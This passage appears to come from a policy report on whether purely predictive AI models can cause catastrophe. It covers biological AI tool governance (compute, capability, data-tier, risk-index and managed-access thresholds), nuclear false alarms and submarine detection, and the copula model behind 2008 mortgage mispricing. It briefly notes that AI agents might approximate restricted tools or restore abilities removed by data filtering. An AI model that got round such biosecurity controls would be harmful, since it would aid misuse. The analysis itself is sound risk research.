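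USAID's DEEP VZN programme started in October 2021 with a planned budget of $125 million over five years. Washington State University led the programme, which was to train people in 12 countries to find and analyse animal viruses. BMJ Group reported that in December 2021, two White House biosecurity officials privately advised USAID to shut it down. The agency did so in July 2023, before field work had begun and with only about a tenth of the money allocated, according to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*.

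It is unclear how much Esvelt's argument influenced the decision. USAID cited only the "relative risks and impact" of its work, and much of the criticism was that a field worker or laboratory might accidentally start the kind of outbreak the programme was meant to prevent. Senator Jim Risch also questioned whether a development agency should be hunting viruses at all, according to the Lewiston Tribune (2023). In June 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended a similar network of ten research centres, calling it "unsafe" without explaining the risk, according to a report reposted by SafetyNews. A laboratory accident requires a physical virus, so the two cancellations are of little help in deciding how to treat a model that only scores sequences.

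### What could biological models do in 2025?

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined what biological models could do in early 2025 and found that a shortage of data was limiting the models. Scientists had collected more than 15 million genetic sequences of the COVID-19 virus but had measured properties such as immune escape for only a small fraction of them. A model needs such measurements to learn what the patterns in the sequences do, because sequences alone only show which patterns are common. Many other data sets were noisy, inconsistent or biased.

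Laboratory testing also remained necessary. Vaccine researchers told the committee that AI had sped up their design work but they still had to test large numbers of designs. Doctors use certain harmless viruses to deliver gene therapy, and researchers have unusually good data on which cells these viruses enter. But nobody could reliably predict how to redirect one to a different type of cell, so developers went through repeated rounds of design and testing. The committee added that better software does not make a weapon easier to physically produce.

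The committee concluded that no existing tool could design a virus from scratch, let alone one that could cause an epidemic. The tools could design a simple molecule, but a virus has many parts that must work together, and a single change can disable it.

The committee also named developments that governments should watch for. The first on its list is a model that predicts with high accuracy how well a pathogen spreads and how it causes disease. Such a model would be purely predictive. Another is any design that needs hardly any laboratory testing. Either would weaken the safeguard that Esvelt's argument relies on, because people would need fewer experiments to believe a prediction.

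### Did AI-designed viruses change the picture?

The conclusion about designing viruses was out of date within months. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, posted a paper on viruses whose complete genomes they had generated with an AI model. *Science* published it in August 2026. The viruses are bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria, and the researchers hope to use them against antibiotic-resistant infections.

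The model is generative. It learned patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, then wrote new genomes. Zimmer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that the researchers built the 285 that looked most promising out of about 700,000 candidates, and that 16 worked. Some multiplied faster than the natural virus they were modelled on. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Patrick Cai, a synthetic biologist at the University of Manchester, called it the first time AI had moved "beyond predicting" sequences to generating entire working genomes.

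"From scratch" needs some qualification, because the new viruses are more than 90% similar to existing ones, as Pappas points out in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* They are also among the smallest and best-studied viruses known, and the researchers had left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. Their work therefore disproves the claim that no tool could design a working virus, but it doesn't show that a tool could design one that spreads among people.

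Laboratory testing is as necessary as before. The researchers built only the best candidates out of hundreds of thousands, and about 94% of those genomes didn't work. Simon Jackson, who studies phages at Waikato University, added that half of the working genomes had picked up mutations, which suggests that natural evolution helped finish the designs.

The shortage of data on function is harder to judge. The model produced working viruses after learning mainly from sequences, so developers may need fewer measurements than the National Academies expected if they only want a genome that functions. Designing a genome with a chosen effect on people is much harder, and the experiment provides no new data on that. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist in Barcelona, thinks limited data will keep limiting these models. He also notes that the results don't explain why some genomes work and others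 don't. Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND told Pappas that nobody has a good sense of how quickly the ability will improve.

In a commentary published with the study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University wrote that the ability to compose viral genomes now exists but "the governance to safely steer it does not" (CIDRAP, *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*). An NIH policy introduced in July 2026 bars experiments that would make biological agents more harmful. It mostly doesn't cover research done only on computers, so it would rarely apply to a model that predicts traits either.

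### Are narrow tools the safer path?

Some experts want science to rely on single-purpose tools like AlphaFold and avoid agents that plan and act for themselves. One told Bettelheim and Owens (*How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, 2026) that adding autonomy creates uncertainty that could be dangerous. A structure predictor can't decide to order materials or hide what it is doing. Griffin and colleagues add that people need scientific training to use biological models effectively, whereas a chatbot can explain things to a beginner.

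Much of the current worry is about beginners. In a survey published in September 2026, 70% of more than 100 national security experts believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the main threat as AI making this easier for less skilled people and states. The known attempts at misuse involve general-purpose models. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five cases in which people used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, though it did not consider this evidence of an imminent threat. Griffin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no credible report of anyone trying to cause harm with a biological design model.

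The lack of reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers can't see how people use biological models downloaded and run on their own computers. Anthropic can detect suspicious requests to Claude because those requests go through its servers.

The opposing view is that narrow tools make the worst possible harm more severe. They could give experts abilities that nobody has today, whereas a chatbot may help more people do what experts can already do. Researchers from several universities warned in early 2026 that biological models can already forecast how pathogens evolve and help design viral genomes, and that developers often release them without basic safety assessments. Few people could use such tools to cause harm, but they would include trained staff in government programmes with laboratories.

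Each view is right about a different danger. Keeping a tool narrow and passive protects against software doing something its users never intended, but not against a user who intends harm, because that person supplies the goal and takes the actions. This hardly matters for AlphaFold, because a protein's shape gives an attacker very little of what they need. It would matter a great deal for a model that could reliably identify viruses capable of causing a pandemic, because a single correct answer could be dangerous and the model would need no autonomy to give it. No such model exists, and the National Academies' evidence suggests that building one would take far more data on function than anyone has collected.

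## Where should the threshold for concern about biological models lie?

Rules strict enough for a model that could reliably pick out pandemic viruses would be far too strict for AlphaFold. Regulators therefore need a threshold, a stated point at which a model receives extra testing, safeguards or restrictions. Researchers and governments have proposed thresholds based on five criteria.

| Basis | What triggers action | Who applies it | Would it cover a model that only predicts? |
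|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training on biological sequences takes more than 10^23 operations | US Department of Commerce, until January 2025 | Yes, if the model is large enough |
| Capability | A test shows an ability that could help cause a pandemic | Developers and governments | Sometimes |
| Data | A data set could teach a model what makes viruses dangerous | Data providers, under government rules | Yes |
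| Individual tools | Experts give a tool a high score for potential misuse | Research institutes that advise governments | Yes |
| Access | Someone asks to use a higher-risk tool | Developers and the platforms that host their tools | Yes |

### Compute

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the Department of Commerce about any model they trained with more than 10^23 computing operations, mainly on biological sequences. California later set a threshold 1,000 times higher for general-purpose models. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield et al., 2025) notes that developers have since built genomic models above 10^23. Developers no longer have to report these models, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

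A compute threshold is easy to apply because developers know roughly how many operations a training run will take, and nobody has to judge whether the model is dangerous or whether it predicts or designs. But GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether compute is a good guide to the risk of such tools. A threshold would cover a huge model of plant DNA but miss a small model trained on rare laboratory measurements of dangerous viruses. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that many biological tools need only modest computing power. GovAI adds that a fairly large number of research groups in many countries build them, so a regulator can't just watch a handful of companies, as it can with the largest chatbots.

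### Capability

Pannu and colleagues would instead test what a model can do. They argue against building these tests around lists of named pathogens, which governments have long used to decide what needs oversight. A list makes a clear rule, but biologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms, and the result may not match any pathogen on the list. A list can also make people less watchful for new dangers.

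The tests would start with abilities that could help cause a pandemic, because a toxin or a disease that doesn't spread can kill many people but does more limited damage than a contagious disease could. Pannu and colleagues base their choice of tests on the 2024 US policy on risky experiments, which covers work that makes a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse illness or evade immunity. They list AI abilities that correspond to each kind of experiment. Most involve design, but a few involve only modelling or prediction, such as using a pathogen's genetic data to forecast how the disease would spread.

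The National Academies' list of developments to monitor gives prediction a more prominent place. It has four entries:

1. Models that predict with high accuracy how well a pathogen spreads and how it causes disease.
2. AI design of complete infectious agents that can replicate.
3. Designs that need hardly any laboratory testing.
4. Better automated laboratories run by AI.

The National Academies don't say that their list is ranked, but its first entry describes a model that could meet the threshold without designing anything. The second has arguably already been achieved for viruses that infect bacteria, while the first hasn't.

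"High accuracy" needs to be defined with a number. In the earlier hypothetical screen of 3 million viruses, fewer than 1 in 100 warnings were correct at 99% specificity. A model with the same sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.991% for half of its warnings to be correct. A rule that covered any model "able to predict pandemic potential" would treat these two models alike, although the first would produce a nearly useless list and the second a dangerous one. It would make more sense to set the threshold for predictors by the share of their warnings that are correct at a realistic base rate.

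Predictors should be easier to test than generators. To find out whether a generated virus works, someone has to build it, which is dangerous. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" tests that avoid building anything harmful. Evaluators can test a predictor by comparing its output with existing measurements that its developers didn't use in training, but such measurements are scarce for the traits that matter most.

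In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues prefer to have experts judge a tool from published work and interviews, partly because this is more feasible than testing it. It is also cheaper, but it relies on what developers have reported. Pannu and colleagues want developers to set thresholds in advance and say what they will do if a model crosses one. Scientists haven't yet agreed on where those thresholds should be.

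### Data

Another approach is to control the data models can learn from. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. Several of the researchers also presented the idea in *Science* in February 2026.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data |
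| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | Traits such as which species a virus can infect, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals |
| 3 | How viruses from families likely to infect people spread, cause illness, evade immunity or resist treatment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural forms |

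Level 0 data would stay open to everyone, and controls would become stricter at each higher level. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would work inside a secure computing environment and take out only results that someone had checked. Health researchers already use patient records this way. The rules would apply only to new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public.

This threshold should affect predictors at least as much as generators, because a model that forecasts a trait usually needs examples with that trait measured. There is also some direct evidence that leaving data out reduces a model's abilities. The developers of two large biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and both models did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses. But if a model is public, other people can add the data back. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors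 later trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect people, and it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

These experiments mostly concern genetic sequences, but the framework's upper levels mainly protect measurements of what the sequences do. Bloomfield and colleagues assume these measurements are especially important, but acknowledge that some models already predict how well viruses replicate from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the framework will protect the wrong data, because millions of viral sequences are already public.

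The National Academies are sceptical of data controls for a different reason. It is hard to tell which parts of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction, so nobody can pick out in advance the few data points that would enable harmful forecasts but not useful ones. Developers would have to exclude large amounts of data, which would hinder research, including work on safer vaccines. Bloomfield and colleagues partly answer this objection by keeping their categories narrow, but they describe the categories as hypotheses that still need testing.

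Data controls are hardest to defend during an outbreak, when laboratories need to share results quickly with people they have never met. The framework would therefore lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary on the proposals, still describes a tension here. Sharing is most valuable in the first days, before anyone has agreed that the outbreak is significant. The exemption also can't be reversed, since the data will remain public after the outbreak ends. It is probably still justified, because forecasts about a circulating virus add little danger and doctors need them immediately.

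### Individual tools

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe, a research institute, found 1,131 biological AI tools from 76 countries for their Global Risk Index, published in September 2025. They selected 57 of the most advanced for closer study and scored each on what it could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it, then combined the scores.

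| Result | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

Two of the index's eight categories are explicitly about prediction, one of pathogens' properties and the other of how pathogens interact with their hosts. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* says several of the Red tools have abilities such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. The assessors therefore treated prediction by existing tools as a serious concern. But a Red rating is an expert judgement about potential misuse, and doesn't show that anyone could cause a pandemic with the tool.

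The 23% figure covers only 57 tools, which the researchers chose because they were advanced, so it doesn't measure how common dangerous tools are among the other 1,074. The index doesn't name the tools it assessed, which is sensible because a ranked list would help people looking for the worst ones. But this also prevents outsiders from checking the ratings.

According to Zakaria, more than 60% of the 13 Red tools are open source. A warning about them may therefore come too late to restrict access. Assessments also go out of date quickly, because most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the study.

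RAND is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, that will keep its ratings up to date. Software will search for new tools, a language model will help sort them, and experts will review the most worrying ones. The public will see summaries, and trusted governments will get the details. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own models, though it stresses that the result won't be a safety certificate. Developers could use the calculator before releasing a model, when restrictions still work.

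### Access

Some models may be too risky to give to everyone but useful enough that they shouldn't be withheld altogether. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes stricter checks on users of riskier tools.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it online |
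|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that scores whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs gene-therapy viruses and is unlikely to work for others | The same users, if they have a reason | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
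| 4, high | A model trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same users, if they have a specific project that needs it | The same users, if they have a reason |

The rules are looser for online use because the developer keeps control of the model and can watch for unusual activity, such as a sudden surge in requests. A person who downloads the model can remove its safeguards and share it. Online access can also help legitimate scientists who lack the computers or skills to run a model themselves.

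In Carter and Butchello's framework, a tool's risk level doesn't depend on whether it predicts or designs. The framework's example of a very low-risk tool only makes predictions, but a tool that only makes predictions could also fit the high-risk description. One potential misuse the framework lists is working out which pathogen traits could make a disease worse.

At level 2, an institutional email address might be enough. At level 3, the developer might check a user's identity documents and publications, and at level 4 ask for proof of funding or call one of the user's colleagues. These checks favour people at rich, well-known universities. A scientist at a new institute in a poorer country may have an equally good reason to use the tool but less paperwork to prove it, so several experts Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria.

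*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for their staff, which it says could begin without new laws. It also proposes screening a tool's output for resemblance to known sequences and monitoring how people use the tool. Output screening makes sense for a model that writes genomes, but a model that returns only a number produces no sequence to screen. For predictors, most of the protection would have to come from checking users and what they submit.

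All this depends on developers agreeing to take part. The commentary on tiered access, by an academic who sits on promotion committees, points out that universities reward scientists for releasing code and models openly, but rarely for running a restricted service, which also costs money for as long as it operates. NTI's paper recommends that funders pay for hosting, which would cover the cost but wouldn't change what universities reward.

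### Are design tools and agents the bigger danger?

The Frontier Model Forum is the industry body for the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. Its July 2026 brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, is mainly concerned with tools that help to design, modify or optimise biological agents, especially when AI agents operate them. The brief says tools for "benign classification, interpretation, or quality control" are not its main focus.

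According to the brief, an AI agent could choose a tool, prepare the inputs and interpret the results, which would let people without training use software that now requires an expert. An agent could also help experts combine tools to do things that no single tool can do. In recent tests cited in the brief, language-model agents could already do some of the initial work of choosing and operating biological tools.

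This emphasis is reasonable for companies whose products are the agents. But the word "benign" leaves open how to treat a dangerous classifier. A model that ranks virus variants by how well they spread may return only a score, but an agent searching for a more contagious variant would depend on that score, much as the drug company's program depended on its toxicity predictor. Such a model might count as a tool for optimisation under the brief's own definition. If regulators instead read the brief as exempting all classifiers, they would miss the first entry on the National Academies' list.

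Agents also weaken some of the other thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents may be able to approximate a restricted tool from published papers, or restore an ability that developers removed by filtering the training data. These controls would then mainly delay misuse, which is still valuable if vaccine makers and public health agencies use the extra time.

### What does the law cover?

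A model trained only on viral genomes could use a hundred times the computation that triggered the old federal reporting requirement and still fall below the 10^26 operations at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. It probably also wouldn't count as broad enough to be covered. New York's law is similar. The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, but Pannu and colleagues note that it excludes models used exclusively for scientific research. These laws could therefore cover a chatbot that helps someone use a pathogen predictor without covering the predictor itself.

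Biosecurity rules leave much the same gap. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), a hackathon project, compared 14 American and four British laws, policies and guidelines with the risks of protein-design tools and found no enforceable requirement that applies before someone orders or makes a physical material. The review was quick and had no legal validation, but official sources are consistent with its finding. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reported that no federal law gave regulators broad authority over AI or its use in biology.

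The main American safeguard is screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA, which a laboratory needs to physically make what has been designed. A 2024 framework required federally funded buyers to use only companies that screen, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The White House released a new national screening policy in November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. That report also describes a federal policy that allows people to develop software that could help design new biological agents, unless the work involves an entity of concern such as a hostile country.

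European rules also concentrate on physical materials. EU export controls cover listed pathogens and laboratory equipment. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would introduce checks on sales of certain synthetic DNA.

An advantage of screening is that it can work regardless of which model, if any, gave the buyer the idea. Although it can stop someone from acting on a prediction, it can't keep the prediction secret.

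### Should governments act now or wait?

Jassi Pannu, who helped to write both the capability and the data proposals, would act before the evidence is certain. She told Axios that experts have repeatedly failed to predict how fast AI improves, so the worst case is worth preparing for even if nobody knows when it might happen. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* adds that dangerous data can't be taken back once it is on the open web. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes current American measures as ill-equipped for the threat.

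Some supporters of early action don't claim that the danger has arrived. In August 2026, RAND published a plan with nine measures, including tiered access to data and tools. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, quotes the plan's lead author, Steph Guerra, as saying that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

Sceptics think these plans rest on thin evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found the research available at the time immature and often speculative, with no sign of an immediate risk from the tools that existed then. The paper predates the first AI-designed viruses, so it is now a better guide to the quality of the early research than to what the tools can do.

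The National Academies' argument that data are scarce and laboratory work is unavoidable has held up better. They add that evolution may be chaotic, meaning that a tiny early difference can lead to a very different result, so even the best models might never predict it. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of how a virus will change over several years. But Esvelt fears that a model could estimate what a particular virus does today, and chaotic evolution is a weaker reason to doubt that.

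Both sides agree that data are the main limit on these models, but they disagree about whether to remove it. The National Academies recommend that the US government build large, high-quality public data sets for biology, because these would speed up the development of vaccines and other defences. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on their report, calls the present shortage of data reassuring for biosecurity, but that reassurance will not last if governments end the shortage. The two aims are compatible only if the new data sets leave out, or restrict access to, the small part that explains what makes pandemic viruses more dangerous.

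A government can lift an unnecessary restriction but can't undo a release, which supports early controls on new data at the highest level and on the few tools that experts rate as most dangerous. That argument alone would justify restricting almost anything, so the controls should stay narrow. There is no good case for applying them to structure predictors or to most research on harmless organisms.

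The sceptics should change their minds if models begin to predict the traits of unfamiliar viruses accurately in blind tests against laboratory results. Researchers could safely test for this ability in the harmless viruses that doctors use for gene therapy, which developers still can't redirect to new types of cell without repeated testing. If a model's predictions let them do so on the first attempt, laboratory work would look like a less dependable barrier.

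The case for data controls would be weaker if models trained with the restricted measurements predicted dangerous traits no better than models trained without them. Prediction would be less worrying if both kinds of model did badly even as data sets grew. If both did well, the danger would be greater than the framework assumes, but restricting those measurements would do little to reduce it. AlphaFold 3's filter delayed some mpox researchers by weeks, and evidence that access checks had delayed vaccine research by months would also weaken the case for controls.

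## Could prediction alone contribute to nuclear war or financial collapse?

Nuclear forces and banks are already prepared to act on predictions, so a wrong prediction could do enormous harm even if everyone who used it meant well. By contrast, a model that identified pandemic viruses would be dangerous mainly if used by someone who had a laboratory and wanted to kill people.

### What happened in the nuclear false alarms?

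On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, reported a large Soviet strike. A technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Bomber and missile crews went on alert. The military cancelled the alert because radars and satellites showed no sign of an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. In June 1980, NORAD's computers reported 2,200 Soviet missiles (Kimball, 2019) because a computer chip had failed.

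In the best-known false alarm, in September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that the system had misread sunlight passing through cloud. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought it unlikely that the United States would start a war with only five missiles and knew that the system was relatively untested, so he did not report an attack.

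### What would a learned classifier change?

None of these failures involved machine learning, and a learned classifier would not have made all of them worse. One trained on years of satellite images might well have recognised sunlight on clouds. But the 1979 tape contained a realistic simulated attack, so a classifier given the same data would probably have reported an attack too.

A classifier built to detect nuclear attacks would have no real attacks to train on. Its developers would have to use simulations, and nobody could check its sensitivity or calibration against actual cases. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that such a model could fail in a real crisis and that its false conclusions could look accurate.

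Real attacks are also extremely rare. Suppose a classifier checks the sensor data once a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in every million checks. It would raise a false alarm about every two years. If the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year and the classifier never misses one, only about 1 alarm in 500 would be real.

Petrov could disbelieve the alarm because he knew something about how the system worked and how wars start. An officer who sees only "97% probability of attack" from a neural network has less to reason with. If the network has already combined the satellite and radar data into that one number, the officer also loses the separate check that ended the 1979 alert.

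Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, adds that AI may leave commanders less time to think, and that people under stress tend to trust a machine over their own judgement. He considers keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on what that means. A human can be in the loop without reviewing a decision carefully, as when officers approved names on military target lists in seconds.

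The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on what a government plans to do with a warning. Leaders who intend to launch before enemy warheads land have only minutes to find the mistake, while those willing to wait may suffer only a frightening hour. Kimball wants nuclear states to give up plans for prompt retaliation. Doing so would make false alarms less dangerous, whether they came from a classifier, a chip or a tape.

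### Could better detection encourage a first strike?

Correct predictions might also make nuclear war more likely. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. States protect this ability by hiding some of their weapons in submarines or on trucks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe the concern that AI could help a rival find these weapons. A state that feared losing them might escalate early in a crisis, even if it did not want war. The AI would have worked as intended and need not have taken part in the fighting.

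Some writers think this danger is approaching. Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering, writes that the ocean "is becoming transparent to the eyes of machines". Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another.

The most detailed recent studies of submarines disagree. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) calculates how long a search would take under conditions that greatly favour the searcher. Ten American attack submarines look for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines. Each missile submarine patrols its own area of 600,000 square kilometres, and the Americans know the boundaries. Two attack submarines search each area at 10 kilometres an hour, with a sensor that detects everything within 10 kilometres and gives no false alarms.

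Each hunter sweeps a strip 20 kilometres wide, so the pair needs 1,500 hours, or about 63 days, to cover an area once. That would be enough if the target stayed still. A moving target can slip into water that the hunters have already searched, and the probability of having found it after $t$ days is then roughly

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-t/63}.$$

The search takes about 180 days to reach a 95% chance of finding a given submarine. The chance of finding all five is 77% by then, but only about 10% after 60 days. A classifier that doubled the detection range would halve these times, but the search would still take months. American submarines patrol an area about ten times larger. The United States could instead follow each of the five submarines from the moment it left port, but this would occupy a large part of the American attack fleet, starting in peacetime.

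Real sensors raise false alarms. Stefanick explains that searching for a submarine means deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine or noise. If operators make the software sensitive enough to detect a very quiet submarine, false alarms overwhelm them. Neural networks can improve this trade-off, but published ones still perform worse when the signal is faint relative to the background noise.

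Stefanick also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. A navy can collect much better training data in its own coastal waters than a distant enemy can, and it can use generative models to make decoy sounds. The ocean may also be getting harder to search. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is shrinking the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas studied.

*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) reviewed the technologies that people most often cite as threats to submarines. Only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, offered better detection, and the improvement was "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". Sanchez considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. He relied on unclassified research, so a secret breakthrough could prove him wrong. But much of his argument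 depends on noise, distance and the speed of a quiet submarine, which limit even an excellent classifier.

These arguments don't all apply to missiles on trucks, which satellites can photograph. Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. Even so, an attacker would have to find almost every launcher at nearly the same time. If a classifier had a 95% chance of finding each of 100 launchers, it would miss five on average, and those five could destroy several cities. The chance of finding all 100 would be about 0.6%, assuming independent errors. The defender can make the task harder with tunnels and decoys.

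A rational attacker would therefore need far better predictions than anyone has demonstrated, but much weaker evidence could frighten a government. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the nuclear risks countries will take depend on their beliefs about technological progress as well as the progress itself. Exaggerated claims about transparent oceans could therefore raise the risk of nuclear war, because a government that wrongly believed its submarines were visible might put its forces on a more dangerous footing.

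### How did one formula help to misprice mortgages?

A predictive model has already contributed to financial harm on a very large scale. Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold slices of the income to investors. Holders of the senior slice were paid first, so they would lose money only if a great many borrowers defaulted. The value of that slice therefore depended on default correlation, the tendency of loans to default together.

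Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, proposed a convenient way to model this, the Gaussian copula, which combines the default probabilities of separate loans into a probability for any combination of defaults. In a common version, each borrower $i$ has a hidden score

$$X_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,M + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i.$$

$M$ stands for the economy, which affects everyone, and $Z_i$ for the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard bell curve. The borrower defaults if the score falls below a cut-off chosen to match their default probability $p$. The correlation $\rho$ determines how much the economy matters compared with luck. In a very large pool, the chance that more than a share $x$ of borrowers default is

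$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\Phi^{-1}(x)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(y)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $y$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. Suppose the senior slice loses money if more than 20% of borrowers default.

| Default probability | Correlation | Chance that the senior slice loses money |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 5% | 0.01% |
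| 5% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 30% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 5% | 2.0% |

Raising the correlation from 5% to 30% makes a loss almost 400 times as likely, even though no individual borrower becomes riskier. Analysts had little data for estimating the correlation, and much of it came from years when American house prices rose. When prices fell across the country, borrowers defaulted together. The copula's bell curves also underestimate how often extreme losses tend to happen together in a crisis.

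Rating agencies used models of this kind mainly for collateralised debt obligations, which bundled slices of many mortgage securities and divided them up again. An error in the first set of slices carried over into the second. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) showed that small mistakes in the inputs could turn a supposedly very safe security into one with a substantial risk of default. The agency Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

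### How much of the 2008 crisis was the formula's fault?

In a 2009 *Wired* article, the journalist Felix Salmon called the copula "the formula that killed Wall Street". Most historians and economists think it played a smaller part in the crisis. In its 2011 report, the commission criticised banks and rating agencies for letting models replace judgement, but its main conclusions were about weak regulation, reckless management and excessive borrowing. Rating agencies also had an incentive to give high ratings, because the banks that issued the securities paid them.

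For two articles published in 2014, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spears interviewed people who had built and used these models. Many of the specialists knew about the copula's faults and disliked it. They kept using it partly because it gave traders a common language and because banks used it to calculate profits, and therefore bonuses. Their doubts make it hard to blame the disaster on a mistaken belief in the formula.

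Without the copula, banks would probably have used another model with similar assumptions about house prices. As the last row of the table shows, underestimating the default probability can make a security look much too safe even when the correlation is right. But a cruder method might have made complicated securities harder to price and sell, so there might have been fewer of them. The formula probably contributed to the mispricing, and the borrowing that banks based on those prices turned the losses into a general collapse.

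The commission reported that nearly $11 trillion of American household wealth had vanished in the collapse and about four million families had lost their homes. The copula only returned probabilities, without generating text or pursuing a goal.

### Why is it dangerous for everyone to use the same model?

Suppose each of 20 banks has its own model, with an independent 5% chance of a ruinous error in a given year. On average, one bank fails each year, and the others can absorb its business. If all 20 use the same model, the average is still one failure a year, but there is now a 5% chance each year that every bank fails at once. A shared model with half the error rate would halve each bank's risk but still leave a 2.5% chance each year of losing the whole banking system.

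Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that a related problem can arise without a crisis. Employers who all adopt the same, more accurate algorithm for ranking applicants can make worse hires overall than if each used its own less accurate method. With separate methods, one employer can spot a good applicant whom another has overlooked.

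Firms can also develop similar models without sharing software. In August 2007, many hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered large losses in the same few days. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggest that one or more funds sold their holdings quickly, pushing down the prices of shares that other funds also owned and forcing those funds to sell too.

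Central banks worry about AI for the same reason. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit together, and compared this with the 2008 financial crisis. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and Britain's financial regulator, the three most common suppliers made up 44% of the outside model providers that firms named, up from 18% two years earlier. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and regulators from major economies, raised similar concerns about shared suppliers and correlated trading.

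These are warnings, and nobody has yet traced a financial crisis to machine learning. Banks that buy the same model may still train it on different customers or overrule it in different ways. Regulators can test how several banks would respond to the same shock, which would reveal a shared weakness that no bank could see in its own results.

### Which kinds of catastrophic risk need agency?

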